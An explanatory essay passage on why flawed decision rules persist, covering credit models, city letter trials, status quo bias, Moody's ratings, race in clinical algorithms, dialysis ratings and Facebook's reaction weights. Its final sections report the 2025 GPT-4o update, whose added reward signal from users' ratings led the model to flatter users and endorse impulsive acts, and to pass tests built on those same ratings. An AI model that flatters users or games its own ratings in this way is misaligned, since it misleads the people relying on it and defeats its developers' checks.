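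Banks kept using the formula despite the crisis of 2007–08, when at times no correlation value would make it reproduce the prices of the safest tranches. They changed an assumption about how much lenders recover after a default but kept the rest, which traders, accountants and risk controllers already understood.

This case is much better evidence than the keyboard, because the users knew about the flaw, had alternatives and explained why they stayed. Their decision to stay is also hard to attribute to weak validation. But coordination was not their only reason, since the standard formula also helped traders collect their bonuses early. No one measured whether the benefits of a joint move to another model would have exceeded its cost, so the case may not meet Liebowitz and Margolis's test for a failure.

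### How well the theory fits

If path dependence keeps flawed rules in place, rules that more people and systems depend on should last longer. The VBAC birth calculator, a standalone tool, was easier to change than lung-test thresholds or mortgage scores, and Johnson and colleagues saw the same pattern in their 40 campaigns. Robodebt is an exception, because it survived years of public criticism even though little else depended on it.

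The theory also predicts that replacement will come in jumps, when a body that can get everyone to switch together acts. The transplant network's ban on race-based kidney estimates took effect at every transplant program on the same day, whereas laboratories, which decide individually, adopted the new equation gradually. VantageScore's share of new mortgages also jumped soon after the regulator opened it to all approved lenders. However, central control can also delay change, as it did at the mortgage regulator and Veterans Affairs.

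Jumps are only modest support for the theory, because an order from above would speed up replacement even if users didn't depend on one another. A better test is whether institutions switch when they can do so alone. A laboratory could move from the 1999 kidney equation to the more accurate 2009 one with some reprogramming, without waiting for other laboratories. Arthur's model does not explain well why most North American laboratories, according to the figure Williams cites, kept using the old one.

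## Why does the existing rule survive even when switching is cheap?

The laboratories that kept the 1999 kidney equation could have switched without waiting for anyone else. They may still have had sensible reasons to keep it, since someone would have had to reprogram the system and check the results. Default inertia is the tendency to keep an existing rule even when switching would take no such work.

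The two look the same from outside because nothing changes in either case. To tell them apart, researchers need a setting where switching takes almost no money or effort. Some have studied the letters that city governments send to residents, and others have given people hypothetical choices.

### Seventy-three trials in thirty cities

Between 2015 and 2019, the North American office of the Behavioural Insights Team, which uses psychology to improve public services, helped American cities test changes to their letters, emails and texts. In one trial, a city sent some people with unpaid traffic fines its usual letter and others a simplified one, then compared how many paid within three months. For *Bottlenecks for Evidence Adoption* (2024), DellaVigna, Kim and Linos contacted every city department involved, starting in March 2021, and asked whether it had kept using the tested version. They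 got answers for all 73 trials, so the sample isn't just a selection of famous failures.

The cities had few reasons to refuse the changes. The changes were cheap, city staff had helped design them, and the evidence came from each city's own residents. Most legal and political objections had come up before the trials began. Even so, departments adopted a tested version after only 20 of the 73 trials (27%).

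The strength of the evidence made little difference. Departments adopted 30% of the changes that had a statistically significant benefit and 25% of those that had no effect or a harmful one. Adoption rose somewhat with the size of the benefit, from 17% in the bottom third of trials to 38% in the top third, but there were so few trials that this could be chance.

Adoption depended most on whether the city was sending the message before the trial. When a trial changed an existing message, the department adopted the change in 14 of 21 cases (67%). When a trial introduced a new message, the department kept it in 6 of 52 cases (12%), and in the other 46 the city stopped sending anything. Two of the abandoned messages had raised the response rate by more than 20 percentage points. Whether a message was new, by itself, predicts adoption with an AUC of 0.78, compared with 0.58 for the strength of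 the evidence.

Before the results came out, 118 researchers, government workers and staff of units like the Behavioural Insights Team predicted them. DellaVigna, Kim and colleagues (2024) compare the predictions with the results in a short brief with the same title as the full study.

| Trials | Predicted adoption | Actual adoption |
|---|---|---|
| All | 32% | 27% |
| No benefit, or harm | 11% | 25% |
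| Statistically significant benefit | 47% | 30% |
| New communication | 30% | 12% |
| Existing communication | 41% | 67% |

The experts were nearly right about the overall rate but wrong about what affected it. They expected cities to follow the evidence much more closely than they did, and they expected a gap of 11 points between new and existing communications when the actual gap was 55. Government workers came closest, with an average guess of 22 points.

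### What the free messages rule out

Money doesn't seem to explain much of the gap between existing and new messages. A city already has a budget for printing and posting its existing letters but not for new ones, yet DellaVigna and colleagues found nearly the same gap for emails and texts, which cost almost nothing to send. The gap was also just as large between trials in the same city, so it didn't arise because badly run cities had more of the new messages.

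The check on electronic messages removes the cost of materials, but someone still has to draw up a list of recipients and remember to send the message. DellaVigna and colleagues describe two steps: setting up a communication, which can take a lot of organising, and choosing its wording, which takes little. They call the difficulty of the first step organisational inertia, but part of it is a switching cost, because it takes up city staff's time.

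The existing letters are a purer test of default inertia, because the department was going to send something anyway and only had to change the words. Departments adopted the new version in nine of the ten trials that found a statistically significant benefit and in five of the other eleven. These numbers are tiny, but they suggest that default inertia has little effect when a routine exists and a tested improvement is ready to go into it.

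This is encouraging for anyone who wants to replace an embedded rule, because such a rule resembles an existing letter. A hospital will go on calculating kidney function whichever formula is in its software. The adoption of kidney equations fits the same pattern. Laboratories replaced one creatinine formula with another far more readily than they adopted the version that also needs a cystatin C test. An extra test costs money and takes effort, so inertia can explain only part of that difference.

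But most disputed rules are harder to change than a letter about parking fines. These cities had volunteered to test their letters, and nobody's reputation depended on the old wording. A routine also preserves whatever is in it, just as it preserved the disproved race points in the STONE score.

DellaVigna and colleagues also asked city staff what would have helped. They got answers about 25 trials in which a department had not adopted a change that worked, and from 45 officials elsewhere. Both groups ranked priority from decision-makers first, and stronger evidence and simple reminders last. One official explained that evaluation came on top of people's normal jobs, so without a manager's interest "it falls off their priority list". These answers agree with the adoption figures, though people don't always know why they failed to do something.

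If the effects lasted, adopting every change that worked would have improved the outcomes the cities cared about by an average of 2.70 percentage points, compared with 0.89 points from the changes they actually adopted.

### People who could switch for nothing

Individuals also favour what they already have. Samuelson and Zeckhauser (1988), in *Status Quo Bias in Decision Making*, gave questionnaires to 486 students, mostly in business schools. In one question, the student had inherited money and had to choose among four investments. Some students read that the inheritance was in cash. Others read that much of it was already in one of the four investments, and that the taxes and fees for moving it were insignificant. The table gives the share of students who chose each investment.

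| Investment | When already held | When the inheritance was cash | When another was held |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moderate-risk shares | 39% | 32% | 29% |
| High-risk shares | 28% | 18% | 21% |
| Treasury securities | 29% | 18% | 17% |
| Municipal bonds | 47% | 32% | 21% |

Every investment was most popular when the great-uncle had already picked it. Samuelson and Zeckhauser combined this question with five others and fitted two equations, in which N is the percentage who choose an option when nothing is already in place:

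share when it is the existing option = 17 + 0.83 × N

share when something else is the existing option = 0.83 × N

If four options would each attract 25% in a fresh choice, making one of them the existing option raises its share to about 38% and cuts the others to about 21% each. The equations also imply that unpopular options gain the most relative to their original share. An option that only 10% would pick in a fresh choice gets about 25% once it is in place.

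The bias affected numbers as well as choices from a list. Students playing a water commissioner had to divide scarce water between a town and its farmers. They gave the town an average of 153,000 acre-feet when the previous commissioner had given it 100,000, and 200,000 when he had given it 300,000, even though they had the same information about the town's and farmers' needs in both cases. A committee reviewing a threshold may well start from the old figure in the same way.

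These choices were imaginary, but Samuelson and Zeckhauser also looked at real ones. Once a year, members of a large American pension scheme for teachers could change how their future contributions were split between bonds and shares, at no cost. Only 28% had ever done so, or fewer than 2.5% a year, though many of the others may have been happy with their split.

Harvard's health insurance offers a way to check this, because new employees have no existing plan to stay in. Among employees aged 32 to 41, 33.0% of those who had enrolled before 1980 were in the traditional Blue Cross plan in 1986, compared with 12.4% of those who had enrolled in the previous two years. If the long-standing members had stayed just because they liked the plan, the newcomers should have liked it about as much. But leaving Blue Cross could mean changing doctors, which is a real burden. When a cheaper version of the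 same plan appeared, 466 members moved to it in one year. As in the cities, switching to something familiar was easier than starting over with something new.

Xiao, Piara and colleagues (2021), in *Revisiting the status quo bias*, repeated four of the original questions with two groups of just over 300 Americans each. The bias reappeared for a public safety budget, inherited investments and a choice of college jobs. It was weak or absent when people chose the colour of a car they had ordered, where switching took the least effort because the buyer only had to tell the dealer.

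That result is hard to explain by inertia alone. In the other three questions, people could imagine drawbacks to switching that the text didn't mention, such as having to make new friends after changing jobs. Some of what looks like bias may therefore be a reasonable guess about those drawbacks. Xiao and colleagues suggest this explanation but did not test it. They also suggest others, such as that people have firmer views about colours than about investments. The bias was strongest for the public budget, perhaps because people assumed that someone had already carefully examined the existing split. Staff who inherit a formula may well assume the same.

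The law can set a default too. Xiao and colleagues describe a 1993 study by Johnson, Hershey, Meszaros and Kunreuther of car insurance in two states. Pennsylvania drivers had a full right to sue after an accident unless they gave it up for a lower premium, and 75% kept it. New Jersey drivers had to pay extra for the full right, and 20% did. A formula that comes with a machine, like the old kidney equation in many bedside analysers, is a default in much the same sense.

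### How Moody's kept revising its model and kept the error

In these examples, inertia means doing nothing, but an organisation can also revise a rule repeatedly without fixing its flaw. Moody's, one of the three large American credit rating agencies, did this before the financial crisis of 2008. In 1996 it had a model for rating bundles of home loans that banks had divided into tranches. It introduced a more elaborate model, called M3, in 2003, and added a version for subprime loans, which go to borrowers with weak credit, in 2006. In July 2007 it downgraded 399 subprime securities issued the year before, and three months later another 2,506 tranches, worth $33.4 billion.

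In *Algorithmic Routines and Dynamic Inertia*, Omidvar, Safavi and Glaser reconstructed what happened from internal documents and testimony to official inquiries, much of it under oath. They name four mechanisms.

Bounded retheorization means adjusting a model slightly when the theory behind it needs rethinking. To estimate how losses on subprime loans would build up over time, Moody's used loss curves for prime loans, which go to safer borrowers, and ran about five variations. It also kept its old links between state house prices and defaults, without considering that prices might fall nationwide. Its chief credit officer testified that years of success may have led managers to "merely fine-tune the existing system".

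Sedimentation of assumptions occurs when an organisation sees conditions change but keeps trusting the same inputs. The share of mortgages with little or no paperwork rose from about 2% at the start of the decade to more than 27% in the years before the crisis. Moody's still assumed that lenders' data were accurate, and one employee recalled that before 2007 people there thought extra checks were unnecessary. Moody's also kept treating the borrower's FICO score as the main predictor of default, although people had learned to raise their scores artificially.

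Moody's did try to look ahead with its new model, which ran 1,250 economic scenarios with different paths for unemployment, interest rates and house prices. But the model built each simulated quarter from the ones before it, starting from recent data, and those data came from a boom. Omidvar and colleagues call this mechanism "simulation of the unknown future". Jay Siegel of Moody's later told investigators that the national fall in house prices, which he put at 38%, was "more stressful than the statistics call for". The subprime version used the same scenarios because the developers reasoned that unemployment in Texas does not depend on the type of mortgage. That is true, but sharing the scenarios meant that any error in them affected both models.

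The fourth mechanism, specialized compartmentalization, is a division of labour in which nobody is responsible for the whole. Mathematicians built the simulation, and committees of analysts used the results as they saw fit. Committee heads gave different guidance on how much extra protection against losses a bond needed for a higher rating, from 10% of its size to a third. Analysts also added their own rules when the output looked wrong to them. In 2007 one of the developers complained in an email that this was leading towards "models that ape analysts' expectations". Analysts can't use a model that copies their expectations to find out whether those expectations are wrong.

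This account describes how revision can fail to address the real problem better than it explains why. Moody's is one extreme case, which Omidvar and colleagues chose because it failed so badly, and they don't compare it with an agency that revised its models well. The witnesses also already knew the outcome, so hindsight may have shaped their accounts.

A simpler explanation is that the market was growing very fast and Moody's wanted more of the business. A model that gave quick and favourable ratings helped it get that business, whatever the analysts assumed about house prices. In their summary for Warwick Business School, the researchers also acknowledge that rebuilding such a model from scratch can be very expensive, so default inertia can explain only part of why Moody's kept it.

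The case shows that the number of revisions is a poor measure of maintenance. An inspector who saw two new models in four years might have concluded that Moody's kept its methods up to date. Counts of updated clinical prediction models could mislead in the same way, since some updates may have left the main flaw uncorrected.

### Who answers for the errors

An official who replaces a rule becomes responsible for the mistakes the new one makes. Usually nobody is responsible for the old rule's mistakes, because whoever chose it left long ago and everyone since has just followed procedure. It can therefore be rational for an official to keep the old rule even when the new one would be better.

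Suppose a formula makes 100 wrong decisions a year. A replacement would correct 60 of them but make 20 new ones, about people whom the old formula treated properly. The total would fall from 100 to 60. The official who approves the change gets some credit, c, for each error it prevents, and some blame, b, for each error it creates. Approving it is worth her while only if:

60 × c > 20 × b

If she gets more than three times as much blame for a new error as credit for a prevented one, she will keep the old formula. That ratio is plausible because most of the 60 people who benefit will never know that the old formula would have failed them, while the 20 whom the new formula fails can point to the date of the change.

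Xiao and colleagues summarise experiments in which people often regretted a bad result more when they had caused it by acting than when they had done nothing. Other research they cite suggests that this difference shrinks when the person had a good reason to act. Regret is not the same as blame from other people, but if blame follows the same pattern, a recommendation from a national body should make change easier, because an official can say that she followed it. That may be one reason why some laboratory directors wanted a national decision on the kidney equation before they switched.

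There is much less evidence about institutions, and most of it is indirect. Omidvar and colleagues cite earlier research in which managers kept to existing spending patterns to avoid risking their careers. The Dutch parliamentary question about violent offenders and OxRec suggests that an official could expect blame if a replacement score led to the wrong person's release. At Moody's, where nobody was responsible for the whole model, the company paid for the errors. It agreed to an $864 million settlement in 2017, according to Warwick Business School, about ten years after the first mass downgrades.

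The city trials don't show how much fear of blame matters. The survey covered seven things that might help staff adopt a change, but not protection from blame. Because the cities had cleared the new messages in advance, staff probably had little blame to fear, yet most of the messages lapsed. So organisations can fail to act even when nobody fears blame, though it may add to the delay when the stakes are higher, as with prison sentences or cancer surgery.

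Publicity can make keeping a flawed rule riskier for officials than changing it, because once everyone knows about an error, whoever leaves it in place has to answer for it. That would fit how quickly agencies acted on Oregon's child maltreatment score and on OxRec in the Netherlands once the criticism was public. Robodebt is an exception, perhaps because ending it would have meant admitting that the debts were wrong. But publicity also makes a problem a top priority for managers, which is what the city staff said they needed most, so the agencies in Oregon and the Netherlands could have acted just as quickly even if nobody had worried about blame.

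## When is keeping a criticised rule the right decision?

An institution can know that a rule is flawed and still be right to keep it, at least for a while. A replacement costs money, leads to mistakes of its own and may be out of date within a few years. Officials who keep a criticised rule therefore aren't always avoiding blame or extra work.

### A simple decision rule

An institution should replace a rule when:

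h × T > S + N

Here h is the harm the new rule would avoid each year, T is the number of years it would be in force, S is the switching cost, and N is the new harm it would do over those years.

Take the formula that makes 100 wrong decisions a year, and the replacement that would correct 60 of them but make 20 new ones. Suppose each wrong decision does $5,000 of harm, switching costs $400,000, and the new formula will be used for five years. Over that time, it would avoid 60 × $5,000 × 5 = $1.5 million of harm and cause 20 × $5,000 × 5 = $500,000 of new harm. The institution should switch, because the net gain after the $400,000 switching cost is $600,000.

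If an even better formula is due in two years, the replacement would avoid $600,000 of harm and the costs would also come to $600,000, so there would be nothing to gain. Mortgage lenders face a similar problem, since new versions of credit scores come out while they are still adopting the previous ones.

This rule gives an error the same weight whichever formula produces it, unlike an official who expects more blame for new errors. Its weakness is that it needs a common unit for very different harms. A new lung equation may give one patient an earlier diagnosis and prevent another from having an operation, and people will disagree about how to weigh these. The totals also don't show who gains and who loses.

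### When waiting pays

Usually nobody knows in advance how good a replacement will be. Suppose the new formula might correct only 20 errors a year and make 40 new ones, adding $100,000 of harm annually. The hospital can switch now, or spend $50,000 on a one-year study that will show for certain which version it is getting. For simplicity, assume that the hospital can't switch back and that either formula will be obsolete in five years. The table shows the average gain compared with keeping the old formula for good.

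| Chance that the new formula is the good version | Switch now | Study for a year, then decide | Wait a year without a study, then switch |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | −$150,000 | +$150,000 | −$200,000 |
| 80% | +$300,000 | +$270,000 | +$160,000 |

At even odds, the hospital should keep the old formula for now and run the study. At 80%, it should switch immediately, because the study would not be worth running. The break-even point is about 77%. If the hospital could easily switch back, it would have less reason to wait.

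If the hospital waits a year and no one runs a study, it faces the same odds and has one year less to benefit. So the need for more evidence justifies a delay only if someone is collecting that evidence. Someone outside the hospital can do this, but if every hospital waits for another to do the study, none will learn anything.

A study is also worthless if no possible result would change the decision. For example, more arrest data would not settle the dispute over COMPAS, because the dispute is partly about values.

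### The argument for using race

Many of the disputed medical rules use race, and some economists and statisticians think that removing it is often a mistake. The economist Charles Manski (2021), in *Patient-Centered Appraisal of Race-Free Clinical Risk Assessment*, argues that removing race would harm patients of all races. To see why, suppose a treatment does more good than harm for anyone whose disease risk is above 12%, and that groups A and B are the same size.

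| Patients | True risk in group A | True risk in group B | Estimate that ignores the group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Younger | 6% | 14% | 10% |
| Older | 10% | 18% | 14% |

A doctor who knows each patient's group treats everyone in B and nobody in A. A doctor who ignores it treats all the older patients and none of the younger ones, so younger people in B miss a treatment that would help them and older people in A get one they would be better off without.

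Extra information about patients can't make the best available decisions worse, and it improves them whenever it would change somebody's treatment. For this general result, Manski assumes that the risk estimates are accurate, that doctors choose what is best for each patient, and that one patient's care doesn't affect another's.

He uses this result to answer the usual objections. Like Williams, who defends the old kidney equation, he thinks a predictor need not be biological, and he adds that it need not have a known cause. Doctors use a family history of breast cancer to estimate a woman's risk without knowing how much of the link comes from shared genes and how much from shared surroundings. Another objection is that many patients find the use of race offensive. He answers that he knows of no research on how many do, or on whether they would still object if it improved their care. He accepts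 that race could become unnecessary once doctors have better information, such as DNA and records of a patient's environment.

His answer to the charge that race-based tools worsen inequity is less convincing, because he assumes that doctors already do what is best for every patient, and critics doubt this.

### How much accuracy is worth

Manski showed that leaving out a useful predictor can do harm, but not how much. Coots, Saghafian and colleagues (2025), in *A Framework for Considering the Value of Race and Ethnicity*, estimated the harm for heart disease, breast cancer and lung cancer. For each disease, they took a recommended risk model that used race and averaged its predictions across racial groups to get a version that did not. They then compared the decisions based on the two versions, adding one point for each person with the disease who got the treatment or scan and subtracting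 a fixed amount for everyone who got it.

The predictions without race were badly calibrated, but 98% of people would get the same decision about heart drugs with or without race. The figures for the two cancers were 97% and 95%. For heart disease, using race added 2.0 points per 10,000 people to the 388 achieved without it. No racial group gained more than 17 points per 10,000 for any of the diseases. The gains were small because the people whose decisions changed were close to the threshold, where the benefits and harms of treatment nearly cancel out.

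Rationing changes this. If only the quarter of people at highest risk could get heart drugs, using race would add about 80 points per 10,000 Black patients, because some of those turned away would have benefited a great deal. These estimates assume that the models with race are accurate, so the real gains may be smaller.

This argument supports keeping race in some tools, but it is narrower than Manski's. For most screening decisions, the medical loss from dropping race may be small enough that other considerations, such as stigma, outweigh it. The loss should matter more when treatment is scarce.

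Some replacements would do more damage than the rule they replace. Coots, Linn and colleagues (2024), in *Racial Bias in Clinical and Population Health Algorithms*, consider a proposal to equalise lung cancer screening rates. In their data, 74% of Black people, 62% of white people and about 35% of Asian and Hispanic people had a lung cancer risk above the recommended screening threshold of 2%. Screening 62% of every group would mean raising the threshold to about 2.6% for Black people and lowering it to 1.2% for Asian and Hispanic people. Some Black people who needed a scan would lose it, while low-risk Asian and Hispanic people would face needless scans and biopsies.

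### What happened when researchers removed race

*Racial and Ethnic Bias in Risk Prediction Models for Colorectal Cancer Recurrence* (Khor, Haupt and colleagues, 2023) tested the effect of including race in models for 4,230 patients in Southern California who had surgery for bowel cancer. The models predicted whether the cancer would return within three years, which could help doctors decide how closely to monitor each patient. The table compares a model without race to one with it, assuming doctors closely monitor everyone with a predicted risk above 5%. Net benefit weighs recurrences caught against false alarms, as a percentage of the best possible result.

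| Patients | Recurrences missed without race | Recurrences missed with race | Net benefit without race | Net benefit with race |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White | 3.1% | 7.9% | 62.7% | 60.4% |
| Black | 8.3% | 7.0% | 72.5% | 70.9% |
| Hispanic | 12.0% | 9.2% | 65.2% | 66.2% |
| Asian, Hawaiian or Pacific Islander | 10.0% | 1.6% | 65.7% | 67.5% |

Khor and colleagues conclude that simply omitting race may make predictions worse for minority patients. The missed recurrences and the calibration results both support this. Without race, the model overestimated risk for low-risk Black patients and underestimated it for high-risk ones. Adding race largely corrected these errors.

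But for Black patients the model without race had the higher net benefit, because it raised fewer false alarms, and it ranked them slightly better, with an AUC of 0.79 against 0.76. Only about 76 Black patients had a recurrence, so the difference between missing 8.3% and 7.0% of recurrences is about one person. For Hispanic patients, closely monitoring everybody would have had a higher net benefit (67.5%) than either model. The study is a good reason to test a race-free model in each group before adopting it, but it is weak evidence for keeping race in the model.

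Removing race had a larger effect on a breast cancer model that helps decide how often to screen. According to *Effect of race and ethnicity on advanced breast cancer risk prediction model*, the model without race predicted only 61 advanced cancers among Black women for every 100 that occurred. The share of Black women's advanced cancers that it put in the intermediate or high risk category fell from 75.3% to 47.5%.

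Race can also compensate for poor records. Zink, Obermeyer and Pierson (2024), in *Race adjustments in clinical algorithms can help correct for racial disparities*, studied bowel cancer in 77,836 people, mostly from community health centres in the American South. A reported family history of the disease raised the odds of cancer by 74% for white participants but made no difference for Black participants, who were also more likely not to know their family history. "No family history" is therefore less reassuring for a Black patient. A formula that ignored race missed this and underestimated Black participants' risk. When the researchers added race, Black people's share of the higher-risk half rose from 66.1% to 74.4%. (Obermeyer also led the study that exposed the health-cost score, so support for race-aware formulas doesn't come only from people who play down bias.)

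### Two replies

One reply is that recorded race is unreliable. The doctor who wrote in Undark describes having to ask patients their race or guess it before a heart-risk calculator would give a result. *Prediction with Differential Covariate Classification* (2025) cites research on children whose recorded race changed over time and on records that disagree about a patient's race. Manski would say it doesn't matter how people are classified as long as the classification predicts illness. But a formula fitted to patients who stated their own race may not work as well in a clinic where a receptionist guesses.

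The more serious reply is that a model's predictions can be accurate because it has learned from past neglect. Suppose 10% of people in two groups of equal size have diabetes, but doctors have diagnosed 80% of the cases in group A and only 60% in group B. A model trained on diagnoses will predict a rate of 7% for everyone if it ignores the group, and 8% for A and 6% for B if it uses it. Using the group makes the model better at predicting diagnoses, but it moves the estimate further from the true rate for B, where doctors already miss more cases.

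The heart association's score for heart failure may have a related problem. Black patients in the data were less likely to die in hospital. Coots and colleagues suggest in their review that this may be because people who already see a cardiologist are more likely to be admitted to the heart unit, and Black patients were less likely to have seen one. The Black patients who were admitted to the unit may have been the ones with better care. The score could then underestimate Black patients' risk at a hospital that mainly serves poor patients.

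This objection doesn't refute Manski's argument, which requires accurate predictions of the right outcome. But anyone defending the use of race in a model has to show first that the model predicts the right outcome. The bowel cancer studies are less open to this objection than a model trained on diagnoses in general, though people with poor access to care can have undetected cancers too.

### The dialysis ratings

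Medicare, the US public insurance programme that covers most people with kidney failure, rates dialysis centres by how many of their patients die. The rating divides a centre's actual deaths by the number expected for patients like its own, according to *The profile inter‐unit reliability*, so a result below 1 means fewer deaths than expected. The expected number has accounted for race, which matters because white dialysis patients die at higher rates than Black and Hispanic patients of the same age, according to a large study cited in *Effects of short-term ambient PM2.5 exposure on cardiovascular disease incidence and mortality*.

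Suppose 15% of Black dialysis patients and 20% of others die each year, for a national average of 18%. These two invented centres each have 100 patients.

| | 80 Black patients, 20 others | 10 Black patients, 90 others |
|---|---|---|
| Actual deaths | 17 | 19 |
| Expected deaths, with race | 16 | 19.5 |
| Ratio, with race | 1.06 | 0.97 |
| Expected deaths, without race | 18 | 18 |
| Ratio, without race | 0.94 | 1.06 |

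Removing race moves the first centre from worse than expected to better than expected, and the second from better to worse, although no patient's outcome has changed.

In July 2025 Medicare stopped collecting race and ethnicity on several forms, including the one for patients starting treatment for kidney failure. It is not yet clear how the agency will calculate ratings without this information. Brown University's *Study shows a small change in dialysis mortality calculations* (2026) reports a simulation of the change, using data from 6,895 dialysis centres from 2017 to 2020. In the simulation, 27% of the centres with the highest proportions of Black patients moved into a better category, as did nearly 22% of those with the most socially disadvantaged patients. About 15% of centres with fewer disadvantaged patients moved into a worse category.

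Defenders of the old formula can point out that a patient might choose a centre because its rating improved, even though its care didn't. If Black patients at a centre die more often than Black patients elsewhere, a formula that ignores race can hide the difference. But critics can cite the same simulation, in which centres serving disadvantaged patients generally had worse ratings when the formula included race, and the gap nearly disappeared when race was removed. If the extra deaths came from poverty that the formula didn't capture, the old formula lowered those centres' ratings for something they couldn't control. The simulation can't show which explanation is right, because it recalculated ratings and did not measure the quality of care.

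Medicare could have dropped race from the formula but kept recording it. When the agency stopped collecting it, it made it harder to check whether the new ratings are fair. Talking Points Memo's *The Trump Admin’s War on Data Is Compromising Major Health Advancements* reports that researchers think a 2009 discovery about why Black Americans get kidney failure more often might not have been possible without decades of these federal records.

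### Telling caution from inertia

An institution that keeps a criticised rule out of caution rather than inertia can explain why, name a test that could settle the matter, and set a date for deciding.

An institution's reason for keeping a criticised rule has to be specific enough to be proved wrong. Researchers can check the claim that "the new equation may reduce lung cancer surgery", whereas "the score is only one factor" could be used to defend any score. The institution should also say, before the reason is tested, what result would lead it to switch. Veterans Affairs gave a specific reason when it paused its new lung equation, and its wish for evidence on patients' outcomes suggests a test, but how defensible the pause is depends on how hard it tries to collect that evidence.

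A deadline matters because each year of delay loses some of the benefit. If the evidence is not available by then, the institution should decide on what it knows or explain what another year would add. Someone also has to be responsible for meeting the deadline. CHCF, a Californian health foundation, notes that clinicians, vendors, specialty societies and insurers share responsibility for clinical algorithms, which makes coordinated action difficult and lets harmful tools persist.

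The kidney task force had all three, and it decided within a year. The Dutch probation service had only one of them, a reason for keeping OxRec's neighbourhood score. Five years after van Dijck's warning, it still had not tested whether the score was a proxy for ethnicity.

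## Do wrong objectives in deployed AI systems persist in the same way?

A company that runs its own AI system can usually change the system's objective without asking anyone. It doesn't have to persuade 6,000 hospitals to reprogram their laboratories or bond investors to accept a new score. If the need to coordinate were the main reason flawed rules persist, wrong objectives in such systems should be short-lived. Some are. Within four days of releasing a version of ChatGPT that flattered its users, OpenAI began withdrawing it. But Facebook gave extra weight to angry reactions for about three years, although its staff had doubts early on.

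### Facebook's points for anger

Facebook's ranking software scores each post for each user and puts the highest-scoring posts at the top of that person's feed. The score combines thousands of weighted signals, many of them predictions of how people will respond to the post. In 2016 Facebook added five emoji reactions to its "like" button: love, haha, wow, sad and angry. From 2017 it counted each of these reactions as five likes, according to the Washington Post article *Five points for anger, one for a 'like'* (Merrill and Oremus, 2021). The article was based on internal documents that Frances Haugen, a former employee, had given to Congress and the US financial regulator.

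Facebook wanted to reverse a decline in how much people posted and talked to each other. It counted an emoji reaction for more than a "like", reasoning that choosing an emoji takes slightly more effort, so the post must have made a stronger impression. Comments counted for even more, up to 30 likes. Facebook used these responses as proxies for a worthwhile experience, but an angry reaction scored as highly as an affectionate one. Mark Zuckerberg, the chief executive, once encouraged people to use the angry reaction on things they disliked, which would have led the software to show them more of the same.

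One employee warned that favouring "controversial" posts could let in more spam, abuse and clickbait. In 2019 the company's data scientists confirmed that posts with many angry reactions were disproportionately likely to contain misinformation, toxic content or low-quality news.

Facebook cut the weight in steps. To see what each step did, suppose a post's score is its likes plus its weighted reactions. A holiday photo gets 100 likes, and a false rumour gets 30 likes and 20 angry reactions.

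| When | Points per angry reaction | Photo's score | Rumour's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| From 2017 | 5 | 100 | 130 |
| From 2018 | 4 | 100 | 110 |
| 2020, first cut | 1.5 | 100 | 60 |
| From September 2020 | 0 | 100 | 30 |

In this example, the rumour still ranks first after the 2018 cut. Like the revisions at Moody's, the cut changed a number but not the assumption behind it, which here was that all reactions were equally good signs.

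In July 2019 some employees proposed counting several reactions as one like each, or as nothing, because angry, wow and haha appeared more often on toxic posts. An employee described this as an easy fix that raised fewer policy concerns than trying to identify toxic comments. Managers rejected a worldwide version at the last minute. A staff member later wrote that "the voice of caution won out". The idea came up again later that year, and the weights again stayed the same.

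Facebook's delay in changing the weights looks like default inertia, because the change was technically simple and needed nobody else's agreement. Caution would be an odd explanation, since the existing weights were also a choice and Facebook by then had evidence of what they promoted. Fear of losing activity on the site may also have played a part. After Facebook cut the angry reaction's weight to zero, its data scientists found that users saw less misinformation and graphic violence and were as active as before. The unchanged activity isn't very surprising, because people clicked "angry" only 429 million times a week, compared with 63 billion likes. Even at five points each, those clicks were worth about 2.1 billion likes. Facebook constantly ran experiments on its feed, so it could have checked for a loss of activity much sooner.

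Techdirt's *Let Me Rewrite That For You* criticised the Post's article for dwelling on anger when the extra weight had applied to all five reactions. The correction is fair, and it makes Facebook a clearer example of a mis-specified objective, because the formula could favour posts that made people angry without anyone wanting users to be angry.

Attempts to limit the damage also failed because of the objective. When Facebook's software judged a post harmful, it could halve the post's score. An average post scored a few hundred, but in 2019 a data scientist discovered that scores had no upper limit, and a few posts scored as much as a billion. Halving a score that high still left the post at the top of the feed.

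### The ChatGPT update that flattered people

OpenAI trains the models behind ChatGPT partly by reinforcement learning. The model writes responses, several reward signals rate them, and training makes highly rated kinds of response more likely. In April 2025, OpenAI updated a model called GPT-4o and added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. A thumbs-down usually means that something went wrong, but users also tend to reward agreement. OpenAI's early assessment, in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), was that this and other changes had together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery.

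A simple invented case shows how this can happen. A model can answer a user's bad business plan frankly or with praise.

| | Main signal | Thumbs signal | Total if thumbs count for 20% | Total if thumbs count for 40% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frank answer | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.74 | 0.68 |
| Praise | 0.6 | 0.9 | 0.66 | 0.72 |

Each signal still gives both answers the same scores as before, but the praising answer gets the higher combined score once the thumbs signal makes up more than a third of the total.

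The new model complimented users, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

Before the launch, the new version had done well on the standard tests, and a small group of users who tried it seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but their main worry was its tone and style, and nobody explicitly reported flattery. OpenAI had no launch test for flattery, though its staff had been discussing the risk for a while. It launched the model based on the test results and the users' response, and later called this "the wrong call".

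The user trial was a weaker check than it seemed because its measures included thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. A model trained to get good ratings should do well on them whether or not its answers have improved. The health-cost score passed its tests for much the same reason.

OpenAI finished releasing the update on Friday 25 April. Late on Sunday it changed the instructions that the model receives with every conversation, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day. The day before the rollback, Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, told Fortune (2025) that the model clearly had different goals from those the company wanted. He pointed out that OpenAI's Model Spec, its published description of how its models should behave, had a section against flattery.

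Several things made this reversal easier than Facebook's. Users could see the flattery and complain immediately, which fits the pattern in Johnson and colleagues' 40 cases, where consumer products were withdrawn quickly. OpenAI still had the old version, so it didn't need to design a replacement. It also had a written standard that the update plainly broke, which left little room to dispute that the update was flawed.

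However, the main account of these events comes from OpenAI. Restoring the old version did not remove the temptation to train on what users like, and the company still described user feedback as often useful. It promised to add tests for flattery and to let problems with a model's behaviour block a launch even when the trial results look good. The second promise matters more, because the next such fault may be one that nobody has written a test for.

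### Tests that reward guessing

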